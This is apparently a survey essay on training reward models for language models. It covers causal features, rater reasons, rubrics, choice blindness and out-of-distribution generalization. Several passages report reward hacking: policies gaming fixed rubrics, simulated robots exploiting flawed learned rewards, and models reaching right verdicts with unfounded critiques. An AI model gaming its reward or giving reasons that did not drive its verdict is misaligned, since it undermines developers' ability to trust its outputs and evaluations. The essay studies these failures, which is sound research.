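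Researchers can also look for features in the data. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the rule that turns texts into features a codebook. One codebook might reduce a political candidate's biography to whether the candidate is a lawyer, and another to whether the candidate served in the military. The right choice depends on the research question. Egami and colleagues warn that researchers who use the same texts to find features and to estimate their effects can mistake noise for an effect. They recommend finding the features in one part of the data and estimating the effects in the rest.

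A conventional reward model doesn't need a codebook, because it uses whatever helps it predict ratings. This is a considerable advantage when the known features are incomplete, as they were for Movva and colleagues.

### Edits that change too much

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of responses and then reverse it back. The final versions received a different range of rewards from the originals, so the rewrites had changed more than the sentiment. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, for example, so comparing an original with its rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of spelling.

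Comparing two rewritten versions removes the effect of changes that every rewrite makes, such as fixing typos, but not of changes that come with a particular edit. For example, making an answer clearer often makes it longer. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) therefore distinguishes the effect of changing one feature with the rest of the text fixed from the effect of assigning a label, which may change other attributes too.

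Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of examples and relevant attributes, and only weakly on the number of spurious attributes. This result explains why the method could work, but the proof assumes perfect edits, in which changing a relevant attribute never affects a spurious one. Real rewrites don't meet this condition, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are imperfect and that changes in quality can alter superficial features.

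### Features that shouldn't sway raters

Even perfect edits would not correct raters' mistakes. If raters who don't know the leap-year rule trust whichever answer has a paragraph, the paragraph causes their choice, and a reward model that has learned every effect correctly will reproduce their mistake.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models on pairs of responses, one of which was edited to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, so the raters didn't share much of the models' preference for these features. The models preferred the version with a list about 90% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, so lists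 evidently sway people too.

The researchers trained reward models against all five features anyway. For each feature, they took pairs of responses that both lacked it, added it to the losing response, and kept the original winner. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The new model was therefore a worse account of how lists affect human ratings. Developers who think formatting shouldn't affect the score might still prefer it, but they can't use edited pairs to test whether that view is right.

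The method of Srivastava and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They define spurious attributes as ones that don't determine quality, which could include features that do sway raters. The labels on their rewritten pairs also come from the instructions given to a language model, not from raters. If that model gets the leap-year rule wrong, it may change a correct 28 to 29, and the new answer would be labeled as better. Developers who want to keep the effect of correctness and remove the effect of length have to decide which of the raters' reactions are mistakes. That decision requires assumptions about values and knowledge, which developers could avoid while they studied only which features cause a rating.

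## The case for training on stated reasons

Developers can edit responses to test whether an extra paragraph sways raters, but the test doesn't show whether raters think it should. To find out, developers could ask raters for their reasons. A rater who picks the long answer about February 2100 might say that it applies the rule for century years correctly, and a reward model could learn from that comment as well as from the choice.

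The argument for training on raters' comments is that a choice alone contains very little information, so a reward model can learn to choose correctly without learning any good reason for the choice. However, comments take more effort to collect than choices and may be inaccurate.

### Right verdicts without sound reasons

Developers often train generative reward models, which write a critique before their verdict, by rewarding only the verdict. The model gets a reward of 1 if it picks the response the rater picked and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that guesses at random still gets the reward half the time.

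Suppose a reward model writes a critique before each verdict, and it finds a sound reason in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so the model will be right in 70% of pairs, and 43% of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training reinforces the critiques that came before those guesses as strongly as the sound ones. If the model guessed equally often on mathematics problems with 1,000 possible answers each, only about 0.15% of its right answers would be lucky.

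*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports how often real models reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which raters explained their preferences, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's critique with the human one. Of Gemini's own right verdicts, 26% came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. On a set of mathematics problems, right answers with invalid working were extremely rare for every model. Developers who train models on mathematics can also turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, but a comparison of two responses always has two options.

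In one example, a rater compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution and preferred the first because the second contained historical errors, such as attributing the Revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. The model also preferred the first, but its critique described both answers as factually correct and praised the first for its structure. A model that judges this way will favor well-structured answers even when they are full of errors.

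"Flawed" here means too different from the human critique, so a critique that found a real fault the rater had missed would also count as flawed. The researchers tested the measure on 49 critiques they had labeled themselves. Gemini agreed with their labels 92% of the time when it compared a critique's main points with those of the human one, but only 73% of the time when it judged the critique without seeing the human one. Human reasons therefore helped it tell good critiques from bad ones.

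### A bonus for matching the rater's critique

The researchers then added the quality of the critique to the training reward:

- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't match the rater's
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique matches

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and output in the wrong format scores −1. A critique matches if its main points overlap enough with the rater's. The overlap score falls when the critique misses one of the rater's points or adds one the rater didn't make. Extra points lower the score because rewarding coverage alone would favor critiques that list everything.

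Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. To use them anyway, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, which reads the question, both responses and the reward model's critique, and predicts the reward above. It learns from pairs that have human critiques, then supplies the bonus for pairs that don't. The reward model's critiques change during training, which makes MetaRM less accurate, so the researchers update it at every step. This worked about as well as using human critiques for every pair. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed did worse than rewarding verdicts alone, which the researchers attribute to conflicting reward signals.

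On all seven test sets, a 7-billion-parameter critique-matching model trained with MetaRM was more accurate than one trained on verdicts alone. The paper gives its average accuracy as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, against 61.6% for the verdict-only model. When the researchers used each model to train a policy, AI judges preferred the answers of the policy trained with the critique-matching model in 52% of comparisons and the other policy's in 39%, although the first policy wrote shorter answers.

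These are gains over other critique-writing models. Score-only models still did better at this size. An earlier Skywork model averaged 68.7% on the same tests, but a 32-billion-parameter version of the critique-matching model reached 73.0%.

### Matching reasons one at a time

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a finer comparison in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 split each rater's comments in HelpSteer3 into single points, keeping those that cite something concrete in the responses and dropping general remarks and repetitions. They kept only cases with three to seven points. The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance before its verdict, and another language model scores from 0 to 1 how well each reason fits each human point.

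Each reason can count toward only one human point, and each point can have only one reason. Suppose the rater's points about the February pair are that 28 is correct, that A explains the century rule and that B gives no explanation. If a model's first reason is that A is correct and explains the rule, it fits two of those points but counts once. If its other reasons are about length and tone, it has recovered one point out of three. Rationale consistency is the average of this fraction over N comparisons:

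rationale consistency = (1/N) × sum over k of (Sₖ / nₖ)

Here nₖ is the number of human points in comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching can reach.

In one case, a user asks for powerful ads for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and adds "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three labeled options with emoji and a heading that describes them as under 100 characters. The human expert preferred B. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B, but their reasons had little in common.

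| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A's slogans exceed 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

o3-mini recovered none of the four points. It preferred B for its emoji, its clear labels and the heading about the character limit, though it hadn't checked whether the ads kept to that limit. If A had carried the same heading, this reason would have favored A equally. Held-out accuracy gives both models full marks for the case.

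Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models, and the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. The scores barely changed when a different language model did the matching. But a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one rater's points a second rater would make. A model limited to five reasons also can't recover all the points of a rater who made seven.

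For training, they multiply two rewards:

reward = R(reasons) × R(verdict)

R(verdict) is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(reasons) depends on how many of the rater's points the model's reasons match and how early in its list the matches come. Each matching reason scores the fraction of reasons that match, counting from the top of the list through that reason. R(reasons) is the sum of these scores divided by the number of points the rater made. If the rater made four points and only the model's first two reasons match, R(reasons) is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If only its second and third match, R(reasons) is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29.

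Under this rule, o3-mini's verdict on the ads would get a reward of 0. The reward with a bonus would still have been 1, because a correct verdict adds to it whatever the reasons. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, the product reward raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench, and the critiques changed even more than the accuracy did.

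| Measure | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the verdicts more accurate but the reasons less like people's. Checking evidence takes effort and rarely changes the reward, so the model learned to pick a winner and praise it. The rise from 25% to 37% is less surprising, because training rewarded almost exactly what this measure counts. On creative writing, which other annotators had judged, consistency rose only 1.4 percentage points over the untrained model.

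The JudgeBench result is better evidence that the reasons helped, because the right choice on JudgeBench is the response with the correct answer, regardless of which one raters prefer. It also contrasts with HelpSteer2-Preference, where a model trained to write out raters' reasons did slightly worse than one trained only on the verdict. That model imitated unstructured comments, while Wang and colleagues' models could use their own words as long as they made the same points. The 30-billion-parameter model also did better than its verdict-only counterpart as a reward model for training a policy. The policy's score rose from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing and from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts, though the second gap is small enough to be noise.

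### Rubrics

Both methods depend on raters having explained some of their choices, whereas a rubric sets out what a good response should do before anyone has chosen. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing. They define a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organized, separable and open to independent checking. With an "analytic" rubric, a grader scores several qualities on a scale. With an "atomic" one, the grader answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives the right number of days.

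Many rubric-based reward models learn their criteria by contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one. This can miss requirements that both responses meet or both violate. If both answers about February give 29, the contrast won't produce the criterion that the answer should be 28. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, instead train a model to write the rubric from the user's request alone. It sorts the criteria into hard rules, which a response either meets or doesn't, and principles, which a second model grades from 0 to 100. The score is

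score = hard rules met + (sum of principle grades) / (101 × number of principles)

The second term is always below 1, so high grades on the principles can't make up for a broken rule. Suppose the only hard rule for the February question is to give the right number of days, and the only principle is to explain the answer clearly. A bare "28" with a grade of 10 scores 1 + 10/101 = 1.10. A long, clear explanation of why the answer is 29, with a grade of 90, scores 90/101 = 0.89.

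The second model can run short programs to check criteria that involve counting or arithmetic. In one test case, the user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. One response contains 16 and the other 13. Liu and Wang's judge counted the p's with a program and preferred the first response in all six runs. An earlier rubric-based model wrote the same rule but checked it by reading and preferred the second response every time.

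Human preferences still determine which examples are used in training. A larger model wrote rubrics and scored both responses without knowing which one people had preferred, and Liu and Wang kept the 73% of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. The resulting system, built from 4-billion-parameter models, averaged 68.1% on eleven sets of comparisons, compared with 66.3% for the best earlier rubric-based model they tested, which has 8 billion parameters, and 65.8% for the best 32-billion-parameter model that reasons without a rubric. The advantage was largest where users had given precise instructions. On ordinary chat comparisons from RewardBench, the system scored 81.0%, while the best 32-billion-parameter models scored 95.3%.

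Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer to produce rubrics that pick the response people preferred. Average accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but agreement with rubrics that experts had written for the same requests fell from 32.1 to 27.0 for chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 for instruction following, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The writer got no reward when its rubric scored two responses equally, so it replaced strict rules with graded principles, which produce fewer ties. Some of the rules it dropped were explicit requirements of the request, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

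Larger models can apply rubrics without being trained as judges. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports an average of 89.4% for such a system, against 84.3% for Skywork-Reward-V2. But the judge had 235 billion parameters and the strongest Skywork model has 8 billion, so size may account for much of the difference.

Developers can even write the criteria by hand and collect no ratings. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories this way. A frozen copy of the model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps because policies learn to game a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, even though this stage of training used no data on what people like.

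### What moved the rater and what would justify the rating

The word "reason" covers several things that these methods treat differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates the reasons that motivate someone, the reasons that explain what they did and the reasons that would justify it. Othello, for example, kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him. She has in fact been faithful, so his false belief explains the killing, and nothing justifies it.

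Suppose a rater picks the long answer giving 29 and writes "A is correct". The rater's motivating reason is A's supposed correctness. The rater's belief that A is correct, which came from the confident paragraph, explains the choice. Accuracy doesn't justify the choice, because the answer is wrong. A reward model trained to match the comment learns the motivating reason, while one that learns the causal effect of the paragraph learns part of the explanation. A rubric with the rule "gives the right number of days" includes a reason that would have justified a choice.

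A justifying reason usually counts only to some extent. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Similarly, one of the human points about the ads counts against the response that won. A list of reasons therefore doesn't determine a verdict until someone decides how much each one matters. The rater's choice contains some information about how much each reason matters, while Liu and Wang's formula fixes this in advance by counting rules first.

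Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should aim for standards that justify behavior rather than for preferences. In their view, people construct preferences as they need them, from reasons and values such as honesty or kindness, and may construct different ones in different contexts. Because preferences change in this way, a general-purpose assistant can't aim for them. The usual theory of rational choice doesn't help, because it requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't specify which ones are acceptable.

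They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They also criticize current training for mixing judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. For example, a rater may prefer a long answer because of its tone but judge a shorter one more accurate.

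If they are right, a reward model that perfectly predicts or explains raters' approval of long, wrong answers has the wrong target. I find this persuasive for questions of fact, where raters themselves would want a developer to disregard their mistakes. It is less clear for matters like tone, where it is hard to say what makes an answer good other than that people like it. People also disagree about standards. Even before the extra training, Liu and Wang's rubrics only partly matched the experts', and a developer has to decide whose criteria the policy should follow.

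### People who justify choices they didn't make

The main objection to training on stated reasons is that people may invent them. To apply the encyclopedia's distinctions, we have to find out what motivated a person, but psychologists have long doubted that people know this about themselves. In a classic study by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences between the stockings instead.

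Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions*, using the kind of task that supplies data for reward models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked the participant to justify the choice. For four pairs per participant, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

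Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. Their justifications for responses they had rejected were as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time to write. One person, comparing answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose one about Venus and its association with the devil. The page then showed them the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. They praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of swaps.

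Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned it, so complaints about the response's quality didn't count. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described them in a questionnaire afterwards but hadn't objected during the task. They may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or wanted to get on with a paid job. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a developer, who receives the same data either way. But it matters for the psychology, because a person who plays along isn't deceived about their own reasons.

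The experiment shows that people can readily write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make. A plausible comment is therefore weak evidence of what caused a choice, even when nobody has swapped anything. The experiment can't show how often raters invent the reasons in their ordinary comments.

Reading reasons can also change what people think. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, on a 1-to-5 scale. When raters also saw a language model's argument against an answer, the average rating fell by 0.94 on one set of questions and 0.76 on another. Arguments in favor raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of right answers, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it seem doubtful. If raters see a model's critique before they write their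 own, a match between the two may reflect the model's influence on the rater.

Language models used as raters have similar problems. Wu had 15 of them choose between two responses and explain why, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine almost never accepted this, but the other six did in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the models that resisted seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it had explained its choice, and 51.7% of the time when it hadn't.

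Even a sincere and accurate report preserves the raters' mistakes. A reward model rewarded for matching human critiques still predicts people, including their reasons as well as their ratings. If raters who don't know the leap-year rule write "A is correct" beside the long answer giving 29, the model will learn to write that too. The ads example shows a milder form of the problem. The user's "count limit 100" could have meant words, and response A, at about 65 words, would then have been within the limit. A model that pointed this out would have lost credit for disagreeing with the rater.

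### Why stated reasons can still help

Choice blindness counts against ratings as well as reasons. A person who doesn't notice that their choice has been swapped probably had no strong preference, and the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Developers who ignore comments for this reason should trust the ratings less too. After a swap, some participants still wrote justifications that described the response they had originally picked, so a developer who read them could have noticed that the recorded choice was wrong.

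A stated reason can also be useful even if it didn't cause the choice, because a developer can check it against the response. In the Lucifer example, a developer can confirm that Venus is the brightest natural object in the night sky after the moon, but that this doesn't explain how Lucifer got the name, which is what the user asked. The click gives a developer nothing comparable to check. This may be why the training by Wang and colleagues worked. They kept only points that cite something concrete, and a model that looks for missing names and broken limits will choose better whether or not they influenced the original rater. Their gains on JudgeBench would be hard to explain if most of the reasons were invented and unrelated to quality.

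Checking a reason takes knowledge the rater may not have had, so checking works best for facts, counts and explicit instructions. A reason like "This poem is more moving" is harder to check. In creative writing, Wang and colleagues' method also did the least to bring models' reasons closer to people's.

Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. A criterion written before the rater has seen the responses can't have been made up to justify a choice, and rubrics derived from the request alone have the same advantage. The Skywork experiment also suggests that criteria help, since raters who had notes on what a good answer should contain produced more useful labels. Someone who has written that the answer must give the right number of days may still pick the long answer that gives 29. But the developer would then have a record of both the criterion and the choice that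 violates it, and could ask the rater to look again.

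## Which reward models generalize to unfamiliar responses

The approaches described so far make different predictions about how well a reward model will score responses unlike any that people compared.

Suppose long answers were usually correct in the training data, but the policy now writes long, wrong ones. Developers who favor plain prediction expect errors where the training data had few comparisons, and expect more varied comparisons to correct them. A model of the raters' values should still rank answers by accuracy if it correctly represents how those values lead to ratings. A model that has learned which features cause ratings should remain accurate when long answers are no longer usually correct, because length and correctness each still have the same effect on ratings. Training on stated reasons should help in the same way if the reasons direct the model to correctness.

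Researchers usually test these expectations with labels generated by a known formula. Raters simulated this way have no mistakes in common, so the tests measure only how well a reward model predicts ratings of unfamiliar responses.

### Robots that pleased only the reward model

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robots, using 52,326 comparisons for each model. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

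| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy moved the robot far faster than anything in the comparisons. The robot performed better as the researchers removed more irrelevant features, such as speed, from the reward model's input.

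A feeding robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In most of the training attempts, the spoon had approached from the front. Let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth in centimeters, with negative values behind it. A sensible reward is −|d|, but the model had learned something closer to −d. These are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, but 20 cm behind it, −|d| is −20 and −d is +20. Removing irrelevant features didn't help, because the spoon's position does cause the preference. The model had learned the wrong relationship between position and reward.

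Leaving out a real cause was worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. In the scratching task, more data, larger networks and cleaner inputs all failed. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the model a ready-made feature indicating whether the robot had scratched successfully.

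Noisy raters also made the policies worse, often without lowering held-out accuracy. One group of reward models had 99.5% validation accuracy but trained worse policies than another group that had 98.5% and had learned from less data. All these models assumed that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better account of the raters' mistakes would have helped. They were also small networks trained from scratch, without a language model's general knowledge.

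### When two good qualities conflict

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a similar test on text. In the UltraFeedback dataset, each response has a score from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and another for instruction-following. They decided the winner of each pair with the formula

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

They then trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on sets of 15,000 pairs. The training data included the texts and the winners but not the scores. In some sets, the more truthful response nearly always also followed instructions better, while in others the two qualities were unrelated. The shifted test contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

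| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation is hard to notice from similar pairs alone. Even the model trained without the correlation did worse on the shifted pairs, probably because opposing qualities leave a smaller gap in total reward. But training with the correlation about doubled the difference between the two tests, from 4.8 points to 9.8.

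The reason is that most pairs in a correlated dataset contain no information about how to weigh the two qualities. If one response is better on both, any positive weights predict the winner. Only pairs in which the qualities conflict can reveal that instruction-following counts three times as much. Under a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

The share of informative pairs is 50% when ρ is 0 and 14% when it is 0.9, so 15,000 comparisons would include about 7,500 informative pairs in the first case and 2,150 in the second. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so ordinary data already has this problem.

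Both qualities caused the ratings, so there was no spurious feature to remove, and all the models were plain predictors. The experiment is therefore evidence that varied data helps, but it does not test whether a causal design would have done better on the same pairs.

### When the prompt reveals the rater's aim

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment did compare designs. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and others judged provocative prompts for harmlessness. An extended version adds synthetic labels for how each kind of rater would judge the other kind's prompts. With these labels, the researchers could vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim, from half of the 30,000 training comparisons to all of them.

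The simplest of the three reward models takes the text and the rater's aim as input and produces a score. The second condenses the text without using the aim, then has separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. The third adds the adversary described earlier, which learns to predict the rater's aim from the condensed text while the rest of the model learns to prevent this. The table shows each model's accuracy on prompts whose type didn't match the rater's aim.

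| Matching comparisons in training | Single output | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Causal structure made up for some of the missing data. The adversarial model did slightly better with 10% of the comparisons mismatched than the simplest model did with 30%. Some of this advantage is unrelated to the link between prompt and aim, since separate outputs also helped when there was no link. The adversary itself added 0.8 points at 50% and 2.6 points at 90%.

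When every prompt matched the rater's aim, all three models failed because no rater concerned with helpfulness had judged a provocative prompt. The adversary couldn't make up for these missing judgments by removing information about the type of prompt. On matching prompts, the adversarial model scored 68.4% and the simplest model scored 64.1%. A developer who chose by ordinary held-out accuracy would have picked the model that did worst on unfamiliar cases.

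Training the adversary also requires knowing each rater's aim, which developers usually can't observe. Yang and colleagues avoid this by having their adversary instead predict the reward from the part of the representation that should be irrelevant to it. They then train the representation to keep information that helps this prediction out of that part. They report more robust reward models on mathematics and dialogue.

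### Turning a reason into a direction

A rater's reason could supply information that the comparisons lack. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with simulated robot arms. One network turns a record of the robot's movements into a vector φ. A fixed language model turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the rater's reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the dot product φ·θ. The method splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

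φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into a part along the reason, φ∥·θ, and a remainder, φ⊥·θ. Suppose a rater prefers attempt A to attempt B "because the cube is larger", and the model scores A higher by 2.0, with 0.8 coming from the part along the reason and 1.2 from the remainder. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would use the whole 2.0. Hwang and colleagues apply that loss to the 0.8 alone and add a penalty of 1.2², or 1.44, which pushes the rest of the gap toward zero. A looser version only encourages the reason's part of the gap to be larger than the remainder's. Both versions also limit how much of the total reward can come from the reason, so that the remainder doesn't vanish.

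In the first set of tasks, the robot faces two cubes and should handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick up or pull it, and always blue when the task was to push or place it. The researchers then swapped the colors. They compared their method with a separate Bradley–Terry model for each task, a single Bradley–Terry model for all the tasks, and a model that used reasons only as an extra training target. The table gives average accuracy over the four tasks after the swap.

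| Reward model | Input: measurements of the cubes | Input: camera images |
|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 80.6% | 32.3% |
| Four tasks together, no reasons | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Reasons as an extra target | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Strict version of the method | 87.8% | 98.5% |
| Looser version | 81.9% | 98.5% |

The models that saw images of a single task did worse than chance because they had learned to look for a color. Training on all four tasks without reasons corrected much of this, since red marked the larger cube in two tasks and the smaller one in the other two. Adding reasons raised the score by another 28 points. With measurements as input, the strict version scored only 1.4 points higher than training on all four tasks alone, and the looser version did worse than a model trained without reasons. On the pulling task, even the strict version scored lower than the model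 without reasons, at 86.0% compared with 90.7%.

Adding reasons helped more than adding comparisons of the same kind. In a two-task version of the experiment, increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task raised the plain model's accuracy at picking from 57.3% to 69.3%. The strict version of the model reached 73.3% with 200 comparisons per task and 91.3% with 2,000. With 1,000 comparisons, a quarter of which had reasons, it reached 78.3%.

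The model needed both the reasons and the penalty on the remainder, which kept it from explaining the choices in some other way. Without the penalty, average accuracy in the two-task version fell from 87.2% to 72.6%.

I think the reasons worked here by helping the network make better use of the varied tasks. The network can't learn what a larger cube looks like from the vector for "the cube is larger" alone. With a single task, it could get a low loss by placing red cubes further along that direction. With several tasks, the same direction has to fit choices where the larger cube is red and choices where it is blue, which is far easier if the direction represents size rather than color. Because every comparison in the main experiment had the same reason, a meaningless phrase might have worked almost as well. Hwang and colleagues tried 16 paraphrases, which raised accuracy at picking from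 82.0% to 86.7%, but all of them described the true cause.

The transfer experiment is better evidence that the content of a reason matters, because the reasons differed from pair to pair. The models were trained on pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and carrying it past a wall, then tested on carrying it with no wall. Simulated raters tended to cite the part of the true reward that most favored the winner, for example "lifts puck cleanly". On the new task, the plain model scored 54.7%, the model with reasons as an extra target 55.3%, the looser version 62.7%, and the strict version 66.3%. These figures are rough because the test had only 100 pairs. On one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall, the plain model did best, scoring 89.3% against 84.3% for the strict version and 82.3% for the looser one.

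Unlike many of Wu's human participants, these simulated raters never made up a reason after the fact. If a rater writes "A is correct" about a long, wrong answer, this method would push the model to connect correctness with whatever that answer contains.

### Scoring a solution without the problem

Language models start with far more knowledge than a network trained on cubes, but as reward models they can also ignore information that matters. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on solutions to mathematics problems with the problem statement removed. The scores changed little, less than when the researchers substituted a different problem, altered the numbers in the original or removed steps from the solution.

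The researchers also used the reward models to choose among several solutions to each problem. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over four sets.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama 8B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Problem and solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 64.7% | 24.0% |

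The Skywork model lost almost none of its benefit when the problem statement was removed, while the Llama model lost about 30%. This is weaker evidence of a fault than the paper's title suggests. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and much of its content, so a good judge could often reconstruct the problem. Both models also did badly when given the wrong problem, so they used the statement when it was there. The danger is a response that correctly solves a different problem, such as one that explains why February 2000 had 29 days when the question was about 2100.

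Ordinary training may encourage reward models to neglect the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that because both responses in a comparison share a prompt, a model can widen the gap between their rewards just by telling the responses apart.

Newer models show some of the same behavior. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) replaced the prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." The responses' scores still clustered by original prompt for every model tested, including the judges Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating, which was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models could apparently still detect traces of the prompt in the response, but they needed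 the prompt itself to match people's view of which prompts had received good answers. Matching average ratings across prompts differs from ranking several solutions to one problem, so this result doesn't rule out the behavior that Xu and colleagues found.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have related weaknesses. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 chains of reasoning and found that five such models failed in different ways. Math-Shepherd, the model most sensitive to changes in position, gave inflated scores, and its correlation with correctness fell by 0.15.

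### Corrections that remove something useful

If a reward model neglects the prompt, developers can train it to favor responses that reflect the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. They used the reconstruction error as an extra signal in training the reward model, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

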